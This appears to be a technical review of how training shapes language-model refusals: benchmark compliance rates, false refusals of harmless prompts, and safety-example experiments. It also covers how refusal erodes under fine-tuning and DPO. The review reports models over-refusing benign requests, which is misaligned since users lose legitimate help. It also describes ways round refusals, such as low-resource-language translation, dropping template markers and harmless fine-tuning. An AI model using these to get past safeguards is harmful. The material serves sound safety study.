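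The judge, a Mistral 7B model fine-tuned by the researchers, makes some characteristic mistakes. When asked for a website promoting eating disorders, one model listed ideas for a site about healthy living, and the judge counted this as fulfilment. Another model wrote a tweet calling climate change a hoax, then added a disclaimer, and the judge counted this as refusal. The second kind of error could understate how often Zephyr fulfils harmful requests, because Zephyr sometimes adds a disclaimer after giving harmful help, as it did with its scam text message.

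### Rates on plain harmful requests

Llama 2-Chat 7B fulfilled 14% of the unmodified requests, and tuned Gemma 7B fulfilled 18%. The second release of Mistral Instruct fulfilled 67%. The first release fulfilled more than 90%, one of the two highest rates among the 56 models.

Zephyr was among the more permissive models. Across all models, requests about harassment, child-related crimes and sexual crimes were refused most often, and the models fulfilled only 9% to 11% of them on average. Zephyr and the first Mistral Instruct fulfilled every request on these topics.

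The totals also imply that Llama 2-Chat and Gemma were cautious well beyond hate speech and crime. The two more contentious areas, inappropriate topics and unqualified advice, contain 200 of the 440 requests. Llama 2-Chat fulfilled about 62 requests in total. Even if all 62 were in these two areas, it would still have refused 138 of the 200, or 69%. The same calculation for Gemma gives a minimum of 60%.

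The second Mistral Instruct fulfilled about 295 requests. Even if that included every request for legal advice and erotica, it must also have fulfilled at least 95 of the 240 requests about hate speech and crime.

Qwen1.5 7B Chat has no refusal rate in this comparison, but Kissane and colleagues had earlier tested Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, the smallest in its family. That model and two other chat models refused 90% of harmful requests on average. Even if the other two refused every request, the Qwen model must have refused about 70%. The 7B version might behave differently.

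### How firm the order is

The gap between Llama 2-Chat and Gemma is small. With 440 requests, a difference of 4 percentage points is only about 1.6 standard errors, so another set of requests could reverse it. The prompt format can reverse it too:

| Prompt | Llama 2-Chat 7B fulfilled | Gemma 7B fulfilled |
|---|---|---|
| Chat template, no system prompt | 14% | 18% |
| System prompt asking for helpful answers | 10% | 15% |
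| System prompt asking for safe and helpful answers | 2% | 11% |
| Chat template markers missing | 44% | 26% |

Llama 2-Chat refuses more than Gemma when the prompt is formatted correctly and less when the format markers are missing, so the two models are best treated as roughly equal. Changing the format doesn't bring either model close to Mistral Instruct's 67% compliance rate. Mistral's rate fell only to 65% when Xie and colleagues removed the randomness from its answers. It fell to 54% when they phrased the requests as questions instead of commands, which is still three times Gemma's rate.

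HarmBench, another public test, contains 400 harmful requests. Its original version applies 16 attack methods to them, so its scores reflect both ordinary refusal and resistance to attack. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page, the HELM Safety leaderboard gives the requests to 81 models without these attacks and uses a different judge. Only the HELM version measures ordinary refusal alone, as SORRY-Bench's plain requests do, and rates from the two HarmBench versions are not interchangeable.

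Other tests with plain requests support this order of the 7B models. Qi and colleagues' judge rated almost none of the answers from Llama 2-Chat 7B or tuned Gemma unsafe, and the two models again differed little. Google's raters preferred Gemma's answers to those of the second Mistral Instruct, and Taraghi and colleagues' judge model rated far more answers safe from tuned Gemma than from the third Mistral Instruct. Three different sets of judges thus favoured Gemma over Mistral. The absolute rates vary widely, partly because SORRY-Bench includes so many requests that would not count as harmful in other tests.

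### Who also refuses harmless requests

*OR-Bench* (2024) measures false refusals of borderline requests, such as a shopkeeper's question about which shoplifting methods to look out for. It has 80,000 such prompts in ten categories, including a subset of about 1,000 that is hard even for strong models.

The test also contains 600 toxic prompts, and the OR-Bench project page plots each model's false refusals against its refusals of these.

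Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* page describes a smaller public release that tests 26 models on 150 harmless and 150 toxic prompts each and detects refusals by matching responses against a list of phrases. With 150 prompts of each type, a refusal rate near 50% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so small differences between models could be due to chance.

The table shows the SORRY-Bench rates alongside Wang and colleagues' results for Llama 2-Chat 7B on OKTest and the hard OR-Bench subset. A dash means the rate is missing.

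| Tuned model | Harmful requests fulfilled (SORRY-Bench) | Harmless requests refused | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 14% | 41% (OKTest), about 85% (OR-Bench hard subset) | Refuses both |
| Gemma 7B | 18% | — | Refuses harmful requests; false refusals uncertain |
| Qwen1.5 7B Chat | — | — | Uncertain |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 67% | — | Helps with most harmful requests |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | Over 90% | — | Helps with nearly all harmful requests |
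| Zephyr 7B | 100% on the three most-refused topics | — | Helps even where most models refuse |

Llama 2-Chat is the only one of these models that clearly refuses both harmful requests and some harmless ones. The first Mistral Instruct and Zephyr probably have few false refusals, since a model that helps with harassment is unlikely to refuse a harmless request, but this is a guess without a test on harmless prompts.

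Gemma is harder to predict. It refuses about as much of SORRY-Bench as Llama 2-Chat does, including most of the contentious requests, which hints that it too may refuse harmless questions. But a model that refuses to give legal advice can still answer a harmless question containing the word "kill".

### What the disclosed training can explain

The results at both ends of the order fit what the developers disclosed. Meta collected safety examples and trained a separate reward model for safety, while Zephyr's developers filtered out refusal-like replies and ranked answers without a criterion for harm. Jiang and colleagues' paper gives a refusal rate for the first Mistral Instruct only with a safety prompt. Xie and colleagues tested the model without one, and it fulfilled more than 90% of their requests. The two tests used different requests, but the safety prompt probably caused most of the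 refusals in the earlier one.

A comparison within the Llama family gives more direct evidence that tuning matters. Vicuna 7B v1.5 has the same base model as Llama 2-Chat 7B, but its developers tuned it on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. It fulfilled 35% of the SORRY-Bench requests, against 14% for Llama 2-Chat. Training on ChatGPT's responses seems to have passed on a fair amount of its refusal behaviour, and Meta's dedicated safety work made Llama 2-Chat refuse more. Vicuna received a system prompt in this test, which probably narrowed the gap.

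Gemma's refusals must come mostly from tuning as well. Google filtered harmful text out of the pretraining data, but this did not produce a base model that refused. In Qi and colleagues' test, the base Gemma gave unsafe answers more often than the base Llama 2. Which part of tuning produced the refusals is unclear, because Google published no safety scores for a checkpoint between SFT and RLHF.

Google disclosed that it tuned Gemma on English data only, which helps to explain why the model refuses less reliably in some other languages. When Xie and colleagues translated their requests into Malayalam, Tamil and Marathi, Gemma's fulfilment rate rose from 18% to between 73% and 78%. In French, which is far more common on the web, it rose only to 26%. Gemma had apparently learned enough Malayalam, Tamil and Marathi in pretraining to answer, but its refusals did not carry over well. Mistral Instruct's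 rate fell in the same three languages, most likely because it could not write a useful answer in them. English-only tuning is probably not the whole explanation, since Llama 3 8B Instruct's rate also rose, by 27 to 38 points.

Gemma's refusals were also easy to weaken. Taraghi and colleagues trained 235 variants of four tuned models on UltraChat and UltraFeedback, the harmless conversation data used to train Zephyr, changing only a small number of parameters in each. Gemma's safety fell more steeply than that of Llama 3, Qwen2.5 or Mistral. Llama 3, for which Meta had described two stages of safety tuning, stayed comparatively stable. Without details of Gemma's safety data, we can't tell whether Google used too little or the wrong kind.

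Fulfilment fell from over 90% to 67% between the first and second releases of Mistral AI's own Mistral Instruct, and the cause is similarly unclear. Jiang and colleagues' paper covers only the first release. The company may have added refusals on purpose, or used newer conversation data that happened to contain more of them.

Alibaba used both DPO and PPO to train Qwen1.5, but to predict how Qwen1.5 7B Chat would treat a harmful request, an outsider would need to know which answers its preference data rewarded. Zephyr's developers used DPO and produced a model that helped with every harassment request, while Meta used PPO, among other methods, and produced one that refused most of the requests in SORRY-Bench.

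## Experiments that add safety examples to supervised fine-tuning

Researchers can isolate the effect of safety examples by training one base model several times, changing only the safety data, and giving every version the same tests. Comparing Llama 2-Chat, Zephyr and other tuned models cannot isolate this effect, because they differ in base model, data and training method. Meta ran a controlled experiment of this kind with Llama 2, but it kept the data private and scored the answers mostly with its own reward models.

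### Safety examples added to LLaMA 7B

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, fine-tuned seven copies of the base model LLaMA 7B, the predecessor of Llama 2. They trained one on 20,000 ordinary examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions with answers written by an OpenAI model. They trained the other six on the same examples plus 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety examples, which made up between 0.5% and 9.1% of the training data.

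The researchers found no suitable public safety data, so they made their own. They took 2,000 questions from a collection in which Anthropic's hired testers had tried to provoke harmful answers, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite them as instructions. For example, "How do I break into a house?" became a request for a step-by-step guide. GPT-3.5 Turbo also wrote the safe answers, most of them refusals, which the researchers reviewed by hand. They trained every version with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones.

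After fine-tuning on Alpaca without safety examples, the model followed harmful instructions as well as harmless ones. It gave unsafe answers to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. Harmfulness began to fall with only 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced it substantially. LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B showed similar patterns.

The main measure was a classifier trained on human ratings of harm from 0 to 4. It wrongly rated helpful answers to ordinary instructions as harmful, probably because it was trained only on conversations with testers. The researchers trained a second classifier with 2,000 helpful examples added, and it also showed a fall in harmfulness. OpenAI's moderation service and a blind manual comparison also favoured the versions with safety data.

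The wording of the safety examples also mattered. Models trained on the original questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on the rewritten ones. Even without safety data, the model tended to disagree when asked whether it agreed with a prejudiced claim, but it would write an argument for the same claim when told to. Refusals learned for one kind of phrasing seem to carry over only partly to another.

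### The cost in capability and false refusals

The safety examples had almost no effect on general capability. The researchers measured this with BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), OpenBookQA (elementary science), PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) and 300 questions from AlpacaEval, with ChatGPT as the judge for AlpacaEval.

| Safety examples | BoolQ | OpenBookQA | PIQA | AlpacaEval wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
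| 0 | 77.16 | 34.8 | 79.65 | 30.17% |
| 100 | 76.88 | 34.2 | 79.65 | 31.17% |
| 500 | 77.13 | 34.8 | 79.54 | 34.17% |
| 1,000 | 77.16 | 35.2 | 79.33 | 30.83% |
| 2,000 | 77.09 | 34.6 | 79.33 | 33.00% |

The AlpacaEval scores vary by up to 4 points, but with 300 questions the standard error is about 2.7 points, so there is no clear trend.

False refusals did rise. Bianchi and colleagues used 50 harmless prompts from an early version of XSTest, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?". The model trained with 2,000 safety examples responded to more than half of them with exaggerated caution. The capability scores did not capture this increase. The first three tests, like multiple-choice TruthfulQA, use fixed answers, so the model cannot refuse, and AlpacaEval contains mostly ordinary questions.

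Suppose researchers test three versions of a model on 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones that contain alarming words. The table shows how the two refusal rates can move together. The 12 comes from Bianchi and colleagues' hand check (44 unsafe answers out of 50), assuming that every safe answer was a refusal. The 51 reflects their false refusal rate of just over half. The other four counts are invented.

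| Safety examples | Share of training data | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 12 | 2 |
| 500 | 2.4% | 80 | 15 |
| 2,000 | 9.1% | 90 | 51 |

The first 500 safety examples add 68 correct refusals and 13 false ones, while the next 1,500 add only 10 correct refusals and 36 false ones. The trade-off in practice also depends on how common each kind of request is. If 10,000 requests include 10 harmful ones and 100 harmless ones with alarming words, going from 500 to 2,000 safety examples prevents one more harmful answer and causes 36 more false refusals.

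Newer models can show a sharper trade-off. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes training Qwen3 8B to refuse harmful political requests. The model's rate of unsafe responses to a broader range of harmful requests fell from 26.3% to 0.1%, but its false refusal rate on XSTest rose from 2% to 74%.

### Balancing refusals with harmless examples

Bianchi and colleagues suspected that their training data contained too few harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) identifies the features of harmful training requests that trigger refusals, then tests adding harmless requests that share those features, paired with helpful answers. Models trained on safety examples and generic Alpaca data developed strong false refusal. The matched harmless examples reduced it and improved the overall balance between safety and helpfulness.

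*Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) tests mixtures of 1,000 to 1,400 safety examples and 600 to 1,400 harmless look-alikes. The best balance came from 1,200 of each, though that number probably depends on the model and the quality of the examples.

The share of ordinary examples in the training mix also matters. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports on a Brazilian Portuguese model with about one billion parameters. When its developers added many more refusals without adding ordinary examples, the ordinary share fell from about 49% to 10.6% and false refusals nearly doubled. Restoring the share corrected most of the problem, but the model still refused some requests about helping a friend in crisis until the developers added more examples of that kind. They compared these versions on only 34 harmless prompts, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

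### Which part of a refusal causes false refusals

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) kept the harmful requests the same and varied the wording of the refusals. They fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 Alpaca examples and 256 of Bianchi and colleagues' safety examples. Most of those safety answers combine a stock statement that apologises and declines with an explanation of why the request is harmful. Kim and Kim trained separate versions on both parts, the statement alone, and the explanation alone.

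They then tested each version on harmless XSTest prompts. Their judge model also counted partial refusals and evasive advice as false refusals, and its labels agreed well with human labels.

| Base model | Statement and explanation | Statement only | Explanation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61% | 52% | 29% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 51% | 44% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56% | 50% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63% | 69% | 35% |

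Training on explanations alone roughly halved false refusals compared with training on both parts. The explanation-only models still complied with at most 6% of the plainly harmful requests in AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct, though in some cases this was slightly worse than the best alternative. Mistral, for instance, complied with 6% of MaliciousInstruct after training on explanations alone and with none after training on both parts. Across four harder tests, including SORRY-Bench, average compliance after the two kinds of training differed by about one percentage point for each base model.

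Moving the statement from the beginning of the answer to the end reduced Llama's false refusals from 61% to 40%. Among the explanation-only versions, naming the requested action gave a false refusal rate of 20%, compared with 34% for a vague phrase such as "this kind of behavior".

A fixed opening seems to cause much of the false refusal problem, even when it contains no refusal. Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every explanation in the safety data, and Llama's false refusals rose from 29% to 56%. When asked how to fix a cracked pipe, the model trained with this opening thanked the user and recommended a plumber, while the model trained without it explained how to use epoxy putty. Replacing the stock refusal with 15 differently worded ones reduced false refusals from 61% to 45%, still well above the 29% for explanations alone.

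Kim and Kim suggest that the model learns to connect a repeated opening with individual words in the request. To test this, they added the refusal statement only to the roughly 51 training answers whose requests contained one chosen word. When that word was "shoot", Llama's compliance with harmless "shoot" questions fell from 88% to 72%, while its compliance with "kill", "drug" and "steal" questions barely changed. But the learned connection was not limited to the chosen word, because compliance with "money" questions also fell, from 60% to 42%, and it fell by at least that much whichever word they chose.

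The probabilities for the first token of the answer support the same conclusion. Kim and Kim measured their entropy, which is near zero when a model puts almost all its probability on one token. On AdvBench, Llama's average entropy was 0.04 after training on both parts and 1.11 after training on explanations alone. An answer that begins with an apology usually continues as a refusal, as Qi and colleagues found when they forced base models to start that way.

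For Llama, a one-sentence explanation about as long as the stock statement worked as well as the full explanation, so length does not explain the result. The advantage of explanations also held with up to 2,048 safety examples and in models from 2 to 72 billion parameters. It appeared even without fine-tuning, when Kim and Kim put safety examples into a URIAL prompt for the Llama base model. The false refusal rate was 48% when the examples contained both the stock statement and the explanation, and 19% when they contained only the explanation.

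They also tested the developers' own tuned versions of their four models. Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 complied with about 70% of harmful requests. The versions they had trained from the corresponding base model, with only 256 safety examples in the training data, complied with at most 10% of requests in either set of harmful requests, so the base model was evidently easy to train to refuse.

### The order of refusal training

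In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained already-tuned models in two further stages and compared the two possible orders. "Knowledge tuning" taught a model to decline questions it could not answer reliably, and "safety tuning" taught it to refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones that looked similar.

The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B Instruct. The last two columns show the percentages of prompts refused.

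| Added training | MMLU | GSM8K | Harmful requests (AdvBench) | Harmless requests (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.90 | 65.50 | 21.35% | 26.40% |
| Knowledge only | 65.51 | 42.30 | 31.35% | 59.60% |
| Safety only | 57.36 | 50.34 | 64.81% | 12.40% |
| Safety, then knowledge | 46.64 | 35.31 | 95.38% | 74.80% |
| Knowledge, then safety | 61.84 | 66.57 | 69.42% | 15.20% |
| Both mixed together | 55.38 | 52.28 | 70.77% | 16.00% |

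Safety tuning followed by knowledge tuning lowered Llama's scores by 16 points on MMLU and 30 on the school mathematics test GSM8K. The reverse order left both scores close to their starting values. Similarly, the MMLU scores of Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B fell by about 8 and 11 points when safety tuning came first, but stayed within 2 points of the originals when knowledge tuning came first.

Safety tuning alone halved Llama's false refusals, and they rose to 74.80% only after knowledge tuning. The second stage seems to have had the stronger influence, and safety tuning had to come last to correct the excessive caution that knowledge tuning caused. This explanation fits the Llama figures better than Son and colleagues' suggestion that safety tuning suppresses answers too broadly when it comes first. Caution may also explain some of the apparent loss of capability. On the general-knowledge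 test TriviaQA, the safety-first version declined 49.5% of questions, up from 17.2% for the original model.

These results come from one dataset for each kind of tuning, and other data might produce a different pattern. The absolute refusal rates also need caution, because Son and colleagues report that the original Llama 3 refused only 21% of AdvBench requests, whereas Du and colleagues found that the slightly newer Llama 3.1 refused 98% of requests from the same collection. Differences between versions within Son and colleagues' study are more informative than its absolute rates.

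### Refusal lost through harmless fine-tuning

People who adapt a tuned model to a new task often add no safety examples, and refusal can then weaken even if the new data is harmless. In *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to fine-tune three tuned models on four harmless datasets. They then asked each model 5,000 harmful questions and had a judge model label the answers. The table shows the unsafe rates.

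| Fine-tuning data | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.44% | 16.00% | 4.12% |
| Singapore culture | 4.10% | 21.74% | 4.44% |
| Python code | 4.32% | 29.76% | 3.22% |
| Science and mathematics | 3.74% | 46.70% | 5.62% |
| Medical questions | 15.34% | 41.16% | 11.12% |

Fine-tuning on any of the datasets made Mistral less safe, but only the medical data substantially changed the safety of Llama 3 and Qwen2. Safety could fall much further on harmful questions disguised with known attack methods, where Llama 3's unsafe rate rose from 36.70% to 95.82% after medical fine-tuning.

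Part of the safety loss came from the format of the answers. Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers as structured, itemised text with the same meaning, then repeated the fine-tuning. With the rewritten medical data, Llama 3's unsafe rate was 4.50%, almost the same as before fine-tuning. With the rewritten science data, Mistral's was 12.24%, compared with 46.70% with the original data. Rewriting the Python data, however, made Qwen2 slightly less safe. Li and colleagues think that models retain their refusal behaviour better when new answers resemble those from their earlier tuning.

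Li and colleagues also found that phrases such as "as an AI" helped preserve safety. Thousands of the answers about Singapore, which GPT-4 had written, contained such phrases. Zephyr's developers had removed similar phrases from their data to make the model more helpful. Li and colleagues do not recommend adding many of them, because repeated disclaimers make a model tedious to use.

Taraghi and colleagues found a smaller average drop in safety when they trained tuned models on ordinary conversations. Across their 235 variants, the share of answers judged safe fell by an average of 2.58 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Gemma had a steeper drop that was significant. The average excludes 19 variants whose ability to converse had deteriorated badly.

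The fine-tuning method mattered more than the number of epochs or the choice between the two conversation datasets. In one set of runs with SFT on UltraFeedback, LoRA raised the share of safe answers by 4.9 points on average. Prompt-Tuning and P-Tuning, which train artificial input tokens and leave the model's parameters unchanged, lowered it by 6.3 and 15.3 points, although two versions of P-Tuning with more artificial tokens raised it by 2 to 3 points. Switching from SFT to DPO made no consistent difference in these experiments, but others have found that DPO erodes refusal.

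Li and colleagues also used LoRA, so the method alone cannot explain why their models often became less safe. The data may explain more, since UltraChat and UltraFeedback consist largely of chat models' answers, which probably resemble the tuned models' own style more than the medical answers did. But Taraghi and colleagues also tried a coding dataset, which lowered safety significantly, and its effect did not differ significantly from that of comparable runs on conversations.

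Averages can hide losses on particular topics. Before fine-tuning, the four models gave safe answers to 98% of requests for child abuse content on average, one of their best results, but this topic had one of the largest falls in safe answers afterwards.

Developers can limit the loss of safety by adding safety examples to the new task's data, but the quality of those examples matters. *DataRx* (2026) adds them to the mathematics data used to fine-tune Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. A small number of examples from the Aegis dataset greatly reduced harmful answers, though adding more sometimes reversed part of the gain. With examples from BeaverTails, another safety dataset, increasing their share made the models less safe, possibly because many were noisy or poorly written.

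## Experiments that separate preference optimisation from supervised fine-tuning

A finished chat model shows the combined effect of all its training stages. To find out what preference optimisation contributes, researchers have to test the same model before SFT, after SFT and after DPO or PPO. Even then, a change after the last stage can come from the training method or from the preference data, so researchers need to examine the data as closely as the method.

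### Five tests at every stage

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li and colleagues compared SFT with preference optimisation in four base models (Pythia 1.4B, 2.8B and 6.9B, and Llama 7B). They used Anthropic's HH ("helpful and harmless") dataset, in which people chose the better of two replies in a conversation with an assistant. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred replies from about 100,000 of these comparisons, then ran PPO and DPO separately from the resulting SFT checkpoint. The reward model for PPO picked the preferred reply in 69% of held-out comparisons.

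| Test | Task for the model | Change from base to final model | When it mostly happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes | Say whether it agrees with 1,152 biased statements | Agreement rose from under 0.4 to over 0.8 | SFT |
| Ethics | Say whether 983 immoral actions are wrong | Missed wrongs fell from 56.8% to 38.3% (PPO) or 40.3% (DPO) | SFT, with further gains from PPO and DPO |
| Truthfulness | Pick the true answer to 817 TruthfulQA questions | Accuracy fell by 25% | SFT |
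| Privacy | Reveal details that the user has just called private (1,800 prompts) | Leakage rose by 12% | PPO and DPO |
| Toxicity | Continue about 1,200 sentence openings that tend to provoke toxic text | Almost none | Slight rise at SFT, slight fall afterwards |

The figures of 25% and 12% are probably relative changes. Li and colleagues summarise the ethics result as a 31% improvement, which matches the relative fall from 56.8% to 39.3%, the average of the PPO and DPO results. If so, a 25% loss would reduce an accuracy of 40% to 30%, not 15%.

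Most of the increase in bias and most of the loss of truthfulness occurred during SFT, which used the same dataset as preference optimisation. Comparing only the base and final models might therefore lead a reader to blame preference optimisation for both changes. PPO and DPO gave similar results on most tests, although only PPO uses a separate reward model. The choice of data seems to have mattered more than the choice between these two methods.

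The experiment provides weaker evidence about the effect of model size. During SFT, the learning rate, which controls the size of each parameter update, was 50 times lower for the two largest models than for Pythia 1.4B. Any difference between small and large models could therefore come from the learning rate rather than from size.

### Why the scores moved

Li and colleagues attribute the toxicity result to the preferred replies, 5.7% of which scored above 0.5 on Perspective API, a commercial toxicity detector, compared with 8.6% of the rejected replies. SFT increases toxicity because it trains the model to imitate the preferred replies, including the toxic ones. PPO and DPO use the contrast between the two replies, and since the rejected one is usually more toxic, they reduce toxicity by roughly the amount that SFT added.

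They suggest that the rise in bias comes from sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Much of the HH data favours helpful replies, and a model may learn from this that people want agreement. They similarly attribute the privacy result to preference pairs about helpfulness, which make a model more inclined to do what the user has just asked without teaching it why an earlier request for secrecy matters.

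The question format could explain two of the results more simply. The stereotype and ethics tests both require a "Yes" or "No" answer. Answering "Yes" means agreeing with a prejudice in the stereotype test and recognising a wrong in the ethics test, where every listed action is wrong. A model that had merely become more likely to say "Yes" would therefore look both more biased and more ethical. Adding harmless actions to the ethics test would show whether the models had learned to tell right from wrong or only to agree more often.

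Tuning also made the models' output more predictable. Li and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text higher probability. Llama 7B's perplexity on its own answers to the toxicity prompts fell from 6.38 before tuning to 6.10 after SFT, then to 5.72 after PPO or 5.94 after DPO. They argue that a narrower range of answers makes any undesirable pattern in the data more visible.

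The researchers used influence functions to connect these changes to particular training examples. Influence functions use the gradients of the loss to estimate how much a model's behaviour would change if one example had more weight in training. The researchers picked out examples they expected to have a bad influence, and the estimated scores mostly agreed. The scores are approximations, so a firmer test would be to remove such examples and retrain the model.

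### Why truthfulness fell here but rose in Llama 2-Chat

Meta found the opposite effect on truthfulness, with Llama 2-Chat 7B scoring almost 24 percentage points above its base model. The test format does not explain why tuning helped Meta's model but hurt Li and colleagues'. Meta's models wrote their own answers while Li and colleagues' chose from a list, but a harder format would lower the base model's score too.

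The training data offer a better explanation. Meta asked its annotators for truthful answers, and the 7B model also learned from answers by the 70B model. In the HH dataset, a language model wrote the replies, and the labels record which one people preferred. SFT trains the model to imitate the preferred reply even when it is false. This fits the finding that most of the drop came at the SFT stage.

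A tendency to agree could also have contributed, because many of the wrong options in TruthfulQA are popular beliefs. Testing Llama 2 7B and Llama 2-Chat 7B in Li and colleagues' format would show how much of the discrepancy comes from the test and how much from the training.

### Refusal lost during DPO

None of these five tests includes requests for help with something harmful, so they do not show how preference optimisation affects refusal. *Similar Models Learn Differently* measures this directly as refusal erosion, the fall in the refusal rate from the SFT checkpoint to the checkpoint after the next training stage.

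The researchers began with OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the generation before OLMo 3, using an early checkpoint taken after 49 billion tokens of pretraining. They made six copies and trained each on 500 million more tokens from a different kind of text. They then ran identical SFT on all the copies with 100,000 examples, some of which taught refusal. Next came DPO with 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, whose scoring criteria do not include harmlessness. They also ran DPO on two of the copies with votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous models.

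The table gives the erosion in percentage points, averaged over three runs. The first column of results is for a version trained without the extra 500 million tokens before SFT.

| Harmful requests | No extra text, UltraFeedback | Web text, UltraFeedback | Safety text, UltraFeedback | Web text, Chatbot Arena | Safety text, Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 21.6 | 11.7 | 8.4 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
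| BeaverTails | 36.7 | 33.0 | 27.8 | 10.2 | 7.7 |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts | 55.0 | 51.9 | 35.7 | 15.5 | 11.7 |
| Average | 37.8 | 32.2 | 24.0 | 9.1 | 6.8 |

The copy with extra web text refused 89.5% of harmful requests after SFT and about 57% after DPO on UltraFeedback. The copy with safety text refused slightly fewer after SFT (88.2%) but more after DPO (about 64%). Testing the two copies after SFT would therefore not have shown which would refuse more after DPO.

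Training on Chatbot Arena data caused much less erosion, but the data contained only about 20,000 usable comparisons, and training lasted about 160 steps, compared with 469 for UltraFeedback. A longer run might have caused more erosion, so the result does not show that human votes are safer than GPT-4's scores.

Refusal can also erode without preference data. Another experiment replaced DPO with reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Refusal fell by 16.9 points in the copy with web text and by 6.1 points in the copy with safety text. Both copies learned the task equally well, answering about 59% of problems correctly. Nothing in this training rewarded helping with harmful requests, so the drop in refusal was a side effect of learning arithmetic.

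These are 1B models, and the main results come from a checkpoint with very little pretraining. After DPO, both copies scored about 25% on MMLU, the score expected from guessing among four options. The effect may be much smaller in a fully trained model. In a repeat of the comparison from a checkpoint with about 4 trillion tokens of pretraining, the copy with web text still refused 99.7% of AdvBench requests, 70.9% of BeaverTails requests and 84.7% of the unsafe XSTest prompts after DPO. These rates average 85%, so its refusal rate cannot have fallen by more than 15 points, less than half the 32.2-point drop in the early model.

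The measurements of refusal seem sound. The researchers searched the opening of each answer for stock phrases, and the WildGuard classifier agreed with their labels on 97% to 99% of answers. One copy refused noticeably more than the other, but WildGuard's ratings showed at most a weak difference in how harmful their answers were. In place of some refusals, the copy that refused less may have given irrelevant or muddled answers, which are common in models this small, rather than dangerous help.

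### Safety text at the end of pretraining

The safety text consisted of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers, and critiques or revisions of those drafts. The researchers also trained one copy of the model on text about how AI models ought to behave. This text contained more refusal phrases than the safety text but gave no consistent protection. Mathematical text and a second kind of web text did not help, while synthetic educational text helped on some tests. The protection therefore does not seem to come from refusal phrases alone or simply from more pretraining.

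The order of the training text also mattered. The researchers trained two more copies of the model on the same safety text and web text, in opposite orders. DPO lowered refusal by an average of 20.9 points when the safety text came last and 35.9 points when it came first. A model can evidently lose most of the benefit of the safety text if it trains on 500 million tokens of other text before SFT.

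The researchers could not explain why the safety text worked. DPO changed the parameters of both copies by almost exactly the same amount, so the difference was not due to a smaller change in the copy trained on safety text. The strength of the refusal direction inside the model did not clearly distinguish the copies either. The result also held in a second model, Pythia 1B, where erosion was 25.3 points with web text and 10.5 with safety text.

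The OLMo copy trained on safety text refused more of the harmless prompts in the hard part of OR-Bench than the copy trained without it, so it had kept a general tendency to refuse rather than a better ability to recognise harm. On Pythia, the false refusal rates were equal. The OLMo copy with safety text also scored 0.9 points lower on average across four capability tests, a gap that already existed before DPO.

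The protection also faded as the 500 million tokens became a smaller share of pretraining. It was 9.1 points when they made up about 1% of the earlier pretraining, 3.0 points at 0.1%, and 0.5 points at 0.0125%. The 3.0-point result varied so much between runs that it may not differ from zero. If the effect depends on this share, a model with 4 trillion tokens of pretraining would need about 40 billion tokens of safety text for the full effect, while the researchers' whole safety collection contained 219 million.

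### How the loss can fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely

The DPO loss for one pair depends only on the margin

$$m=\beta\,\Delta_\theta(x,y_w)-\beta\,\Delta_\theta(x,y_l)$$

where $\Delta_\theta$ is again the change in an answer's log-probability since SFT. With $\beta=0.1$, two very different outcomes can give the same result:

$$0.1\times 5-0.1\times(-15)=2\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.1\times(-10)-0.1\times(-30)=2$$

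In both cases the loss is $-\log\sigma(2)=\log(1+e^{-2})\approx 0.127$, well below the starting value of 0.693.

| Outcome | Change in log-probability, preferred | Change in log-probability, rejected | Margin | Loss | Effect on the preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer gains | +5 | −15 | 2 | 0.127 | About 148 times as likely |
| Both answers lose | −10 | −30 | 2 | 0.127 | About 22,000 times less likely |

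The second outcome is common. In Zephyr's training log, both kinds of answer had lost probability by the end of DPO. The change is less drastic than it looks in the table, because the figures are for whole answers. Over a 200-token answer, a change of −10 in log-probability makes each token only about 5% less likely on average, and the model may still write almost the same text.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this effect likelihood displacement. It notes that DPO has improved many chat models anyway, so the displacement is often harmless. Because the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to 1, the lost probability moves to other answers, and the danger depends on which ones.

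Suppose a model has three possible answers to a harmful request: a polite refusal with probability 0.50, a blunt refusal with 0.40, and harmful help with 0.10. The training pair prefers the polite refusal to the blunt one. The two refusals share many words, so pushing the blunt one down can drag the polite one down with it. If the polite refusal falls to 0.30 and the blunt one to 0.05, the margin is

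$$0.1\times\log\frac{0.30}{0.50}-0.1\times\log\frac{0.05}{0.40}\approx 0.157$$

and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.618. Training has succeeded by its own measure, but the probability of harmful help has risen from 0.10 to 0.65.

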